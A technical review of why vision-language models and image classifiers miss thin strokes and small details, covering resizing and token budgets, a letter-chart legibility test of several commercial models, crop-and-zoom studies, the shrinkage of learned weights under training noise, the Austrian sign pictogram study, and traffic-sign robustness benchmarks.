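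The grid of squares works like a filter whose stride equals its width. If the picture moves by a few pixels, a stroke may fall in a different square or split across two. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats this as a separate source of aliasing. Its method runs the same model with the grid in several positions, lines up the results and averages them. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) instead redesigns the layers, starting with the one that creates the tokens.

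In *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) measure an object's size by the number of tokens it spans per side. With 28-pixel tokens, the running example's sign spans 2.1 tokens at 17 m and 0.7 at 50 m. On artificial pictures, the share of targets that models found rose gradually as the targets spanned more tokens. The size at which a model found half of them ranged from less than 0.3 to 1.28 tokens across models.

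The number of tokens used to represent a picture can affect whether a model finds a small mark, even when the pixels stay the same. Gemini 3.8 lets the caller choose this number. Shi and colleagues found that the model located 44%, 54% and 71% of targets 8 pixels wide at its three token budgets. Larger budgets are an inefficient fix, because the number of tokens grows with a picture's area. Doubling the number of tokens gives each object only 41% more tokens per side.

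### An eye exam for seven models

Vohra and Xu measured how much detail survives all these steps by giving seven models a test like an optician's letter chart. Each picture showed a random five-character code, printed in black on a small white label on a plain grey canvas. The codes used a set of 22 letters and digits that left out look-alikes such as O and 0. A thick red ring around the label made it easy to find.

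The capitals came in ten heights from 4 to 128 pixels, and the canvases came in four sizes from 1,024 by 768 to 8,000 by 6,000 pixels. With 20 codes for each combination of height and canvas, the exam had 800 pictures. For each model and setting, Vohra and Xu fitted a curve to find the readable height, meaning the height at which the model would get half the codes exactly right. The table gives this height in pixels of the original picture.

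| Model and setting | 1,024 canvas | 2,048 canvas | 4,096 canvas | 8,000 canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, native | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, standard | 4.4 | 6.8 | 12.5 | 24.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, native | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, standard | 4.3 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high | 4.8 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
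| GPT-6 Luna, auto | 4 to 6 | 4.2 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| GPT-6 Luna, high | 4.1 | 5.0 | 10.2 | 17.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, auto | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, default | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

Sonnet's readable height rose from 4.2 pixels on the smallest canvas to 12.0 on the largest. The service shrinks the largest canvas to about 28% of its width, so the 12-pixel letters are 3.3 pixels tall when they reach the model. In common plain typefaces, a capital's strokes are roughly an eighth as wide as the letter is tall. If that ratio holds here, resizing thinned the strokes from 1.5 pixels to 0.4, and Sonnet still read half the codes. The readable heights on the smallest canvas may be slightly too high, because they lie close to the smallest height in the exam.

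Comparing Claude's two settings directly tests whether shrinking explains the loss. On the two largest canvases, the native setting keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the standard one. If only shrinking mattered, letters would have to be 1.74 times as tall under the standard setting. On the largest canvas, the measured ratios were 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet. On the 4,096 canvas, both were about 1.55, and the 95% confidence interval for Sonnet excluded 1.74. Shrinking therefore explains the ratios on the largest canvas very well, but those on the 4,096 canvas only approximately.

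Gemini's token count is a poor predictor of what it can read. At its high setting, Flash could read letters 0.15 tokens tall on the smallest canvas and 0.06 tokens tall on the largest. Flash behaves as if the service shrinks each picture to a fixed width, about 2,300 to 2,600 pixels at this setting, before converting it to tokens. At its lowest setting, Flash needed letters 26.7 pixels tall on the largest canvas.

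Vohra and Xu also checked whether the models falsely reported reading text that was far too small. When the letters were less than half the readable height, no model got any code right, and none reported reading more than 14% of the codes.

The eye exam and the other studies of vision-language models discussed below vary size and resolution, not sensor noise, so their results don't apply to noisy pictures taken at night.

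### Losses without shrinking

Resizing cannot explain all of Qwen's results. Its host passes the three smaller canvases to the model at full size, yet the readable height rose from 5.4 to 6.2 and then 9.0 pixels. Only the largest canvas is shrunk, which should raise the readable height from 9.0 to 15.2 pixels, very close to the 15.1 that Vohra and Xu measured.

*Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) tested five families of models for losses of this kind, using 1,000 questions about images. In one test, Schild and de Melo placed each picture on a larger white canvas without changing its pixels. They suggest this could hurt performance by changing how the picture falls on the grid of squares, or by adding blank tokens that draw some of the model's attention (the weight it gives each token) away from the relevant ones.

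Padding the picture in both directions lowered accuracy by at most 10%, and hardly at all in models that accept pictures at their original size. Padding it in only one direction lowered accuracy by 5 to 18%, although it added fewer tokens. Schild and de Melo conclude that very long or tall pictures disrupt how models encode position. That can't explain Qwen's problem in the eye exam, where all four canvases were 4:3, but diluted attention might. Padding may do little harm on ordinary questions, where most details are well above the limit of legibility, but still matter for letters right at that limit.

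Shi and colleagues found another loss, unrelated to size. When they put eight pieces of an engineering drawing into one request at an unchanged scale, the share of symbols that GPT-5.6 found fell from 77% to 47%. They attribute the drop to each request having too much to search and report. That does not readily explain Qwen's decline in the eye exam, where each picture contained one clearly marked label. Even if an observer had to search the whole canvas, 16 times as many tokens would raise the previous section's search cut-off by only about a fifth, while Qwen's readable height rose by two thirds. The cause of Qwen's decline remains unknown.

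### Small details in real photos

Vohra and Xu also asked the models 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photos, taken from three public benchmarks. Every question included the option that the image did not show enough detail to tell, and choosing it counted as wrong. They sent each photo whole, then as an overview with four or nine overlapping tiles cut from the original. For the questions that a model got right with tiles but wrong with the whole photo, the last column of the table shows how often the model gave its wrong answer with a stated confidence of at least 70 out of 100.

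| Model | Correct with whole photo | Correct with up to nine tiles | Confidently wrong when the detail was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2% | 73.7% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | 83.5% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6% | 70.5% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1% | 80.5% | 43% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6% | 65.7% | not comparable |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7% | 83.7% | not comparable |

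Tiles added 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points for Claude and Gemini. OpenAI's models gained more, mostly because OpenAI's default rejected 215 of the 601 photos. Sol answered 79.0% correctly on the photos it received. The last column has no comparable figure for OpenAI because most of the lost details were in photos that its models never received. Qwen got only whole photos and scored 71.5%.

When a detail was lost, the Claude and Gemini models chose the "not enough detail" option about half the time. Otherwise they answered wrongly, Claude usually with low confidence and Gemini always with a confidence of 70 or more. Yet Gemini had rarely claimed to read illegible codes. Vohra and Xu think the question format explains much of this difference, because a multiple-choice question always offers a plausible guess. Chance also accounts for some of the cases, since between 8 and 37 answers per model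 changed in the opposite direction, from right to wrong, when tiles replaced the whole photo.

Tiles do more than undo the shrinking. On the 304 photos that Claude received at full size, tiles still added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. On the 297 photos that the service shrank, they added 16.8 points for Haiku and 17.2 for Sonnet.

### What recovery after cropping shows

The 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues used 4,370 questions from TextVQA, a collection of questions about text in photographs. They grouped the questions by how much of the picture the answer's text occupied: less than 0.5%, 0.5 to 5%, or more than 5%. They asked each question twice, first with the whole picture alone and then with the picture plus a square crop around the answer, enlarged to the model's input size. The table gives accuracy without and with the crop.

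| Model | Small text | Medium text | Large text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12% → 56% | 20% → 52% | 36% → 46% |
| InstructBLIP | 22% → 70% | 31% → 62% | 45% → 53% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39% → 70% | 48% → 65% | 51% → 57% |
| Qwen-VL | 56% → 70% | 65% → 75% | 69% → 71% |
| GPT-4o | 66% → 76% | 73% → 81% | 69% → 72% |

Without the crop, all five models did worse on small text than on large text. With the crop, four did at least as well on small text, and Qwen-VL came within a point, so the questions about small text were not harder in themselves.

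If cropping and enlarging an image raises a model's accuracy well beyond what chance would produce, the original pixels must already have contained the evidence for the right answers. A crop copies pixels from the original image, and enlarging it calculates new pixels from those copies, so neither step adds information from the scene.

Cropping also makes the text easier to find, so the models could originally have failed because they didn't find it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by measuring how much attention each model paid to the answer's location compared with other areas of the same size. In most layers, the location received more attention than those areas, by about the same margin whether the answer was right or wrong. This suggests that when the models answered wrongly, they had usually found the text but couldn't make out its details, although attention is only indirect evidence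 of what a model uses.

Cropping from the original restores pixels that resizing removed and also spreads the region over more tokens, so a corrected answer doesn't show which step lost the detail. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, separated these effects in three open models. They collected 2,753 wrong answers that an enlarged crop from the original had corrected. Then they made a second crop from the shrunken picture the model had already received and enlarged it to the same size, which gave the region more tokens but no new information.

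When the first picture had a seventeenth of the original's pixels, or about a quarter of its width, the second crop still corrected 47 to 73% of the errors. Enlarging a random area corrected only 1 to 3%. Much of the detail therefore survived the resizing, but the model could use it only when it covered more tokens.

At that level of shrinking, about half of the text errors needed the original pixels to correct, compared with 23% on V\*Bench, a set of questions about small objects. Enlarging text helped only up to about four times its starting size per side, while objects kept improving up to 6 to 12 times. Fine markings, like text, depend on thin strokes for their meaning, so they may also need the original pixels more often than objects do. Ge and colleagues used models of only 7 to 8 billion parameters and chose each crop from the known location of the answer.

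If a crop doesn't help, the image may still contain the detail, because a tight crop can remove the context that gives the detail its meaning. *Visual Funnel* (Jung, Go and colleagues, 2025) compared a single crop with three crops that took in progressively more of the surroundings. On TextVQA, the single crop raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model from 70.1% to 76.0%, and the three crops raised it to 79.8%. Similarly, a model given a crop of a few stripes on a road sign might also need to see the rest of the pictogram.

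### Small objects in 2026

*Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on objects that cover at most 1,024 pixels, the area of a 32-by-32-pixel square. The test has 18,204 multiple-choice questions about counting, naming or locating these objects in driving, aerial and underwater scenes. GPT-5.2 was the best model overall at 59.0%, compared with 82.5% for people and 25% for random guessing. In driving scenes, the best model scored 65.6% and people scored 84.9%.

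The human figures appear to rest on few answers. In the driving scenes, every human score is a multiple of 1/21, which suggests about 21 questions per task. GPT-5.2 scored higher than people at counting objects of a named type in those scenes, with 86.8% against 81.0%. The questions are about whole objects such as vehicles and pedestrians, so they don't measure whether a model can make out a stripe or a gap inside one.

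Shi and colleagues tested models newer than GPT-5.2, including GPT-6.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. When targets were 1.5 tokens wide, GPT-5.6 could find roughly 90% of them with up to about 130 in one request, and GPT-6.1 could do so with more than 300. That limit rose from about 16 for Gemini 3.8 to more than 40 for Gemini 4. Newer models also tend to need fewer tokens per object, but an object in a large picture can still get too few. One engineering drawing was 11,236 pixels wide, and its symbols were 74 pixels wide. Sending the whole drawing within a limit of 2,500 tokens shrank each symbol to about 13 pixels, or 0.4 of a token.

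## Why training can teach a classifier to ignore a marking

A marking can survive the camera, the resizing and the first layers and still have no effect on the classifier's answer. Training adjusts the classifier's weights only to reduce its errors on the training pictures. If using a marking does little to reduce those errors, because it is usually too faint or because the rest of the picture already gives the answer, the classifier may learn to ignore it even when it is clearly visible.

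### How noise shrinks a weight

The effect is easiest to calculate for linear regression, which multiplies each feature of a picture by a weight and adds up the results. In this example, the feature is the strength of one stroke. The correct output rises by w for each unit of strength, and the strength varies between training pictures with variance λ. The model receives this strength plus random noise with variance σ².

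If the feature is independent of the others, regression sets its weight to the covariance between the noisy strength and the correct output, divided by the variance of the noisy strength. The noise has nothing to do with the correct output, so the covariance stays at wλ. The variance, however, grows from λ to λ + σ². The learned weight is therefore

w × λ / (λ + σ²)

With σ² = 0.15, a feature with a variance of 4 keeps 96% of its weight, while a feature with a variance of 0.04 keeps 21%.

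Fine markings have low variance because they cover few pixels. If a marking appears in half the training pictures, its variance is a quarter of its contrast squared times its area in pixels. The table applies this formula to three markings. A noise level of 0.39 corresponds to σ² = 0.15. The strongest Gaussian noise in yamle's benchmark code for pictures 64 pixels wide has a noise level of 0.18.

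| Marking | Variance | Weight kept at noise 0.18 | Weight kept at noise 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 patch, contrast 0.5 | 4 | 99% | 96% |
| 1 × 8 stroke, contrast 0.5 | 0.5 | 94% | 77% |
| 1 × 4 stroke, contrast 0.2 | 0.04 | 55% | 21% |

The share also equals d′² / (d′² + 4), where d′ is the marking's detectability in the training pictures. A marking with a d′ of 2 keeps half its weight.

Shrinking the weight is the right choice for noisy pictures, because a large weight would amplify the noise. But when the same model receives a clear picture, the faint stroke moves the output only 21% as much as it should, even though it is plainly visible.

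Mixing clean and noisy training pictures only partly solves this in a linear model, because the model applies the same weights to both. If half the pictures have no noise, the average σ² is 0.075 and the faint stroke keeps 35%. A deep network could in principle learn to respond differently to clean and noisy pictures.

Blur alone doesn't shrink a weight in this way. If blur halves the stroke's contrast in every training picture, regression can double the weight to compensate. If the pictures are also noisy, halving the contrast cuts the faint stroke's variance from 0.04 to 0.01, and the model recovers only 6% of the stroke's effect.

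### What a weak cue adds

Even if a classifier still gives a marking some weight, the marking may contribute little when another part of the picture distinguishes the classes better. Suppose two equally common classes differ in a large figure with a d′ of 4 and a thin marking with a d′ of 1. If the noise in the two cues is independent, adding the marking raises d′ only from 4 to √(4² + 1²), or 4.12.

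| Cues used | Errors per 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5,000 |
| Thin marking only | 3,085 |
| Large figure only | 228 |
| Both | 196 |

When the two classes also differ in their figures, using the marking as well as the figure cuts the error rate only from 2.3% to 2.0%. When they share the same figure and differ only in the marking, using the marking cuts the error rate from 50% to 31%. The marking is equally visible in both cases, but using it prevents about 60 times as many errors in the second.

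Once a model uses the strong cue, the usual training method makes the weak one harder to learn. The method changes the weights in proportion to the gap between the model's predicted probability and the correct answer. For a typical picture in this example, the large figure alone is enough for a probability of 99.97%. The gap is then about 1,500 times smaller than for a picture with a predicted probability of 50%, so the picture contributes almost nothing to learning the thin marking. Most of what the model can still learn about the marking comes from the few pictures in which the figure is unclear.

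A perfect learner would still give the weak cue some weight, because using it reduces errors from 228 to 196. Real training has limited time and pictures, so a classifier may never achieve such a small gain.

### The Austrian and German pictograms

The thin zebra stripes on the Austrian crossing sign may be an example of a marking that a classifier learns to ignore. Maletzky and colleagues studied them while comparing three sets of pictograms: the current Austrian set, a proposed Austrian replacement and the German set. The replacement's designer had avoided thin lines and small patches to help human readers, and the researchers wanted to know whether the design also affected recognition by machines.

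They chose 18 prohibitory and 6 warning signs. They cut seven round signs and seven triangular ones out of photographs of Austrian motorways taken in 2014. Software replaced the pictogram on each sign while keeping the original colours and perspective. With mirror images, this gave 14 base pictures for each sign class.

Each base picture then went through 250 rounds of damage, each applying one of ten corruptions, such as noise, blur or rain, followed by downsampling at one of five levels. Corresponding pictures in the three designs received the same damage, down to the position of the raindrops, so only the pictogram differed. The researchers repeated the whole procedure three times and produced 756,000 pictures.

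The study used two kinds of network, a design by Li and Wang that had scored 99.66% on a German traffic-sign benchmark and a small 20-layer ResNet. For each pictogram design, it trained a separate model of each network at every level of downsampling, plus one on all levels together. With three repeats, this made 108 models.

The table gives the results for the Li-Wang models trained on all levels and tested on the design they were trained on.

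| Design | Accuracy on all 24 signs | Accuracy on pedestrian crossings | Pedestrian crossing read as cyclist crossing | Cyclist crossing read as pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Austrian | 98.89% | 97.40% | 1.87% | 0.93% |
| New Austrian | 98.68% | 99.27% | 0.27% | 0.00% |
| German | 98.85% | 99.20% | 0.13% | 0.47% |

Overall accuracy hardly differed between designs, and statistical tests found no significant difference at any level. With only three repeats, these tests could easily miss a small difference. Averaging over 24 classes also obscures a problem with one of them. Misreading 1.87% of pedestrian crossings as cyclist crossings lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, yet the pedestrian crossing was the worst-read sign in the current Austrian set and the second-best in the new one.

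Models lost about 15 to 23 percentage points of accuracy on designs they had not seen in training, and a few signs caused most of the loss. Models trained on the current Austrian signs recognised 70% of the new pedestrian crossing signs and 29% of the new cyclist crossing signs. Training on all three designs brought accuracy back above 98% on each.

To see which parts of the pictures the models used, the researchers made attribution maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards from a model's output, dividing it among the units of each layer until every pixel has a share. For each model and sign, they averaged the maps over all the test pictures that the model had classified correctly.

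For models trained on the new Austrian or German signs, the maps attributed much of the classification to the zebra crossing. For models trained on the current Austrian signs, they attributed it to the person and none of it to the crossing.

### Did corruption cause the neglect?

Maletzky and colleagues blame corruption for the neglect, and the regression formula supports the idea in principle. Their data, however, fit several other explanations.

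Both current Austrian crossing signs show a zebra crossing made of thin patches, and they differ mainly in the figure on the crossing. Ignoring the stripes should therefore not make the signs much harder to tell apart, unless the stripes differ in shape or position. The higher confusion rate could instead mean that the two figures look more alike in the current design. The German comparison is weaker still, because Germany has no cyclist-crossing sign and the researchers had to use its general cyclist warning sign.

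The maps show that the models also ignored large, clear elements. On the sign that warns of a driver going the wrong way, all the models ignored the car at the top and nearly all of the arrow, because the two cars at the bottom were enough to identify the sign. The models may have ignored the thin stripes for the same reason, even if the stripes were visible.

If downsampling caused the problem, the current design should do about as well as the new one under mild downsampling and fall behind as downsampling increases. The table shows pedestrian-crossing accuracy for models trained and tested at a single level of downsampling.

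| Network and design | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li-Wang, current Austrian | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.0% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| Li-Wang, new Austrian | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 95.0% |
| ResNet, current Austrian | 94.7% | 94.3% | 96.0% | 91.0% | 90.7% |
| ResNet, new Austrian | 99.3% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 96.3% |

The current sign does worse at every level in both networks, so the difference is unlikely to be specific to one architecture. But the gap already exists at level 1 and doesn't grow steadily. Perhaps the stripes are too thin even at level 1, particularly for the Li-Wang network, which takes pictures only 48 pixels wide, so the stripes are a quarter fewer pixels wide. Or perhaps the gap has little to do with the stripes. Each figure is based on 300 test pictures, so a difference of one percentage point is only three pictures.

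The levels differ only in downsampling, so they don't isolate the effect of noise either. Noise and the other corruptions also came before the downsampling, and that order preserves thin strokes better than a distant camera does. So the stripes may have been easier to detect in the noisy test pictures than on a real road at the same distance.

All the warning signs in the test set came from one photograph and its mirror image. The 1.87% confusion rate is 28 of 1,500 pictures over the three repeats, and the 0.27% rate is 4. That difference is too large to be chance if the pictures are independent, but they all share the same sign, angle and lighting, so another photograph might give a different gap.

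One result suggests that models can depend on bold stripes. The models trained on German signs recognised 98.4% of the new Austrian pedestrian crossing signs, which have bold stripes, but only 85.5% of the current ones, which have thin stripes. The rest of the pictogram also differs between the two designs, so the stripes may not explain the gap.

The researchers did not run an ablation, in which they would have erased the stripes from clear pictures and checked whether the answers changed. They also did not train a comparison model on undamaged pictures, which would show whether corruption contributed to the neglect. An averaged map can also hide occasional use of a marking, for example in the least damaged pictures. The models therefore plausibly neglected the stripes, but the study does not establish why, or whether this caused the misreadings.

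### Noise in training and Patch Gaussian

Other experiments changed the training pictures and measured what the networks stopped using. Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, compared ways of adding noise during training. They first used CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes. Adding Gaussian noise across the whole picture, with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, made the network more robust to noise but less accurate on clean pictures.

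Their alternative, Patch Gaussian, adds noise only inside a randomly placed square. The noise can be ten times stronger, but the network still gets clean detail from the rest of the picture. The table shows the results for one network. The last two columns give its error on corrupted pictures relative to ordinary training, so lower is better.

| Training | Accuracy on clean pictures | Relative error, all corruptions | Relative error, without noise corruptions |
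|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise everywhere | 94.1% | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Patch Gaussian | 96.6% | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Training with noise across the whole image improved robustness almost exclusively to noise, while Patch Gaussian also helped with other kinds of damage. Patch Gaussian's advantage on clean pictures was smaller on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 scored 76.4% with ordinary training, 75.6% with noise across the whole image and 76.0% with Patch Gaussian. The larger ResNet-200 lost no accuracy on clean pictures with either method at the settings the researchers selected, which suggests that a bigger network has enough capacity to learn both robustness and fine detail.

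To find out why noise reduced accuracy, Lopes and colleagues added wave patterns to the pictures, from coarse to fine, and measured how strongly the network responded. Networks trained with noise everywhere had learned to filter out fine patterns in their first layer. They also did worse on pictures that contained only fine detail, while networks trained with Patch Gaussian did about as well as those with ordinary training. The researchers used stronger noise here than for the accuracy figures to make the effect easier to see, so the analysis is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

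They also trained an object detector on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Training with noise across the whole image lowered the detector's score on clean pictures from 15.6 to 13.1 for small objects and from 48.3 to 44.0 for large ones. Large objects lost more points, but small objects lost a larger share of their score, 16% compared with 9%. Patch Gaussian raised both scores slightly, to 16.1 and 50.3. This fits the idea that training with noise makes a network neglect small features, but even a small object in COCO is usually much bigger than a thin stroke.

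### Networks trained without fine detail

*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) describes a more drastic experiment, in which the training pictures contained no fine patterns. Modas's thesis, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), includes this work and gives the details.

The researchers represented each CIFAR-10 picture as a sum of wave patterns, much as JPEG does, and kept only the coarsest quarter. By calculation, a long line one pixel wide keeps about half its contrast after this filtering. They then measured how much they had to change a picture's fine patterns to change a network's answer. The changes had to be much larger for the network trained on filtered pictures than for one trained on the originals, so training on filtered pictures had made the network nearly insensitive to fine patterns.

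The network trained on filtered pictures still scored 89.7% on the original, unfiltered ones, only about 3 percentage points less than the ordinary network. But the ordinary network scored just 27.5% on filtered pictures. The fine patterns added little to the accuracy a network could reach, yet the ordinary network had learned to depend on them heavily. The accuracy gained from a cue is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular model relies on it.

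A network can also stop using fine detail after learning to use it. Modas describes a network trained on two versions of CIFAR-10 together, one with only coarse patterns and one with only fine ones. The researchers then trained it for 30 more epochs (passes through the training data) on the coarse version alone, and then for 30 more on both.

| Stage of training | Accuracy on coarse version | Accuracy on fine version |
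|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 86.6% | 57.3% |
| Then coarse only | 87.8% | 10.0% |
| Then both again | 86.1% | 59.1% |

Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time. The network lost the ability to use the fine patterns, even though using them had not reduced its accuracy on the coarse version. Adapting a working sign reader to a batch of blurry pictures could have a similar effect, but the experiment used photographs of animals and vehicles and removed the fine patterns completely, while real blur and noise usually leave some of them.

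Removing fine patterns from the training pictures in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, did not reduce accuracy. Modas explains that networks trained on MNIST use mostly coarse patterns. The strokes are thick enough for the digits to remain recognizable after filtering, so the result is little evidence of how filtering would affect thinner print.

### Why large features win

Networks can also ignore a small feature that is clear and more reliable than the alternative. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) used artificial pictures to test which features networks rely on. The networks relied more on features with a stronger signal and less noise, whether these were shapes, textures or colours.

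*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right class, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square at random positions, and the colour of each shape gave a clue to the class. The researchers changed a clue's availability by making its shape larger or smaller.

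Researchers compared a ResNet-18 with a statistically optimal classifier on images where two shapes of different sizes each gave a clue to the class. When both clues were right 90% of the time, the network relied too heavily on the larger shape, and more so as the difference in size grew. When the larger shape was four times the size of the smaller one, the network favoured it even if it was the less reliable clue.

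Hermann and colleagues found the same preference in simple networks trained on lists of numbers. Linear networks showed almost no preference, but adding a single layer that sets negative values to zero created one, and it was stronger in deeper networks. The features differed in strength but had no added noise, so the shrinkage formula cannot explain the result. Their mathematical analysis of a two-layer network also predicts the preference, but it relies on approximations and assumes a very wide network.

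The preference appears in photographs too. A ResNet-18 trained to recognise birds relied on the background more than the background's reliability justified. When the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed its colour, the network did better on pictures with a misleading background. A classifier might similarly favour the walking person over the stripes on an Austrian sign because the person covers more pixels.

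Training can also make a small marking dominate if the marking is clear, always in the same place and a good guide to the answer. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) had a network separate the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels appeared in one corner of 95% of the images in the first group and 5% of those in the second. The patch covered only about 1% of the picture, but the features that the network learned fastest focused on it.

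Lim and colleagues also derived how much influence a feature keeps in a linear network after training. In their simplest case, the training pictures fall into separate groups, each with its own feature. The influence of a group's feature works out as

πm² / (πm² + σ²)

where π is the group's share of the training pictures, m is the strength of its feature and σ² is the variation within groups. This is the shrinkage formula again, with πm² in place of λ. If m² is 4 and σ² is 0.15, a feature found in half the pictures keeps 93% of its influence, but a feature found in 1% of them keeps only 21%. Rarity can therefore have the same effect as faintness. In this formula, σ² covers every difference between pictures in a group, including lighting and position, so even a camera without noise would not prevent the effect.

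### Excessive invariance

A robust classifier should give the same answer when a change doesn't affect the meaning of a picture. Excessive invariance means the answer also stays the same when the meaning changes. For example, a classifier might answer 8 whether the gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8 are open or closed.

Adversarial training can push a model towards ignoring a marking. It changes each training picture in the way that most increases the model's error, within a fixed limit, and keeps the original label. One common limit is on the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. For adding or removing a marking in a grey picture, this equals the marking's contrast times the square root of its area. If the gaps that separate a 3 from an 8 cover 12 pixels, closing them at a contrast of 0.5 takes a change of 0.5 × √12, or about 1.7. With a limit of 2, the training may therefore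 turn a 3 into an 8 and still label it a 3.

Training with random noise is much less likely than adversarial training to teach a classifier to ignore a marking. Random noise of a similar total size spreads over the whole picture and very rarely takes the exact shape of a missing stroke, while adversarial training searches for the most damaging shape.

Modas found that adversarially trained networks became less sensitive to all kinds of patterns, especially the finest ones. The adversarial changes contained hardly any fine patterns, at least on CIFAR-10, where he measured them, yet the networks had stopped using some fine features that they relied on under ordinary training. After further training in which just 100 pictures had adversarial changes, a network became much less sensitive to those changes around those pictures, while its overall accuracy stayed at 90%.

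Modas also cites an argument that excessive invariance lowers accuracy on normal pictures. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Lopes and colleagues, an adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on clean pictures, compared with 96.2% for ordinary training. Its error on corruptions other than noise was also 16% higher. These results are consistent with a loss of useful detail, but neither experiment changed a small marking that determines the correct answer and checked whether the network's answer changed too.

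### When ignoring a marking is reasonable

If the walking person and the triangular border already identify a pedestrian crossing sign, a model can ignore faint stripes with little loss of accuracy. Ignoring them may even improve accuracy, because rain streaks and sensor banding can look like stripes. This holds only for the signs and conditions in the training pictures. Ignoring the stripes becomes a problem if a new sign shows the same person without them, or if dirt covers the person.

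Ignoring a marking is dangerous when the marking changes what the sign requires. The Austrian axle-weight sign in Maletzky and colleagues' study always read "2,4t", and the model only had to name the type of sign. No picture showed "24t", so detecting the comma could not improve any answer, and training would not reward a model for learning it even if every picture were perfectly clear. The models scored 99.67% on this sign, but that figure doesn't measure whether they could read the limit.

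When the critical sign is rare, a classifier can ignore the marking that distinguishes it and still have high average accuracy. Suppose two signs differ only in one marking, and the rarer sign makes up one in 1,000 pictures. A model that always predicts the common sign is 99.9% accurate but misses every rare one.

Even an ideal classifier misses many rare signs if it is designed only to minimize errors. If the marking that separates two signs has a d′ of 4 and the signs are equally common, the classifier misses 2.3% of each. If one sign is 1,000 times rarer, the classifier needs stronger evidence to choose it and misses 39% of the rare signs. With a d′ of 1, it misses practically all of them. When missing the rare sign is much worse than a false alarm, a lower cut-off can recover many of these cases, but only if the model still responds to the marking.

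## What tests on signs, letters and small objects have found

Benchmarks for road signs, handwriting and object detection measure how much accuracy a model loses on whole signs, letters or objects as the picture gets worse. None of the benchmarks described below varies stroke width and noise independently, so they give only indirect evidence about thin marks. A direct test would change only the width of the marking and keep the picture, contrast and corruption the same.

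### Road signs

Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) published *CURE-TSR*, a set of more than two million cropped pictures of 14 types of sign, taken from Belgian street videos and a game engine. They used film-effects software to apply 12 types of corruption at five levels of severity. In their main experiment, they trained seven simple classifiers on 7,292 clean photographs and tested them on 200,040 corrupted ones. The most advanced was a network with only four layers.

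Codec errors, which are faults in encoding or decoding video, did the most harm. They lowered every classifier's accuracy by at least 30% at level 1 and at least 46% at level 5. But the simulated codec error moves parts of the picture to the wrong place, so some of the sign may be missing from the crop, which makes the loss little evidence about thin strokes. Severe blur and overexposure lowered accuracy by at least 27%. Darkening lowered it by a few percent at most, because the software adjusted each picture's brightness before classifying it.

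The task also required little fine detail. Speed-limit signs form a single class, so classifiers did not have to read the numbers. An earlier Belgian benchmark shrank its pictures to 28 by 28 pixels. If Temel and colleagues did the same, the 10 mm stroke on the 60 cm sign from the earlier calculations would be less than half a pixel wide before any corruption.

A detector must find a sign before it can identify it. In *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions*, Temel, Chen and AlRegib (2019) applied the same kinds of corruption to 49 Belgian street videos and used 15 of them for testing. They ran the two best entries from a 2017 competition, and on clean video Entry I found 29% of the signs and Entry II 7%.

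The table shows how much of this recall (the share of real signs found) each entry lost. The last two columns show the losses in the entries' average recall and average precision (the share of reported signs that were correct).

| Corruption | Recall lost, Entry I | Recall lost, Entry II | Average recall lost | Average precision lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codec error | 95% | 89% | 93% | 79% |
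| Overexposure | 98% | 66% | 92% | 71% |
| Rain | 100% | 35% | 87% | 55% |
| Loss of colour | 100% | 10% | 82% | 32% |
| Haze | 100% | 2% | 79% | 11% |
| Snow | 87% | 14% | 72% | 11% |
| Dirty lens | 87% | 8% | 71% | 28% |
| Gaussian blur | 89% | gained 6% | 70% | 18% |
| Noise | 68% | 39% | 62% | 1% |
| Lens blur | 59% | gained 11% | 45% | 12% |
| Darkening | 52% | 0% | 41% | 19% |
| Shadow | 21% | 17% | 21% | 8% |

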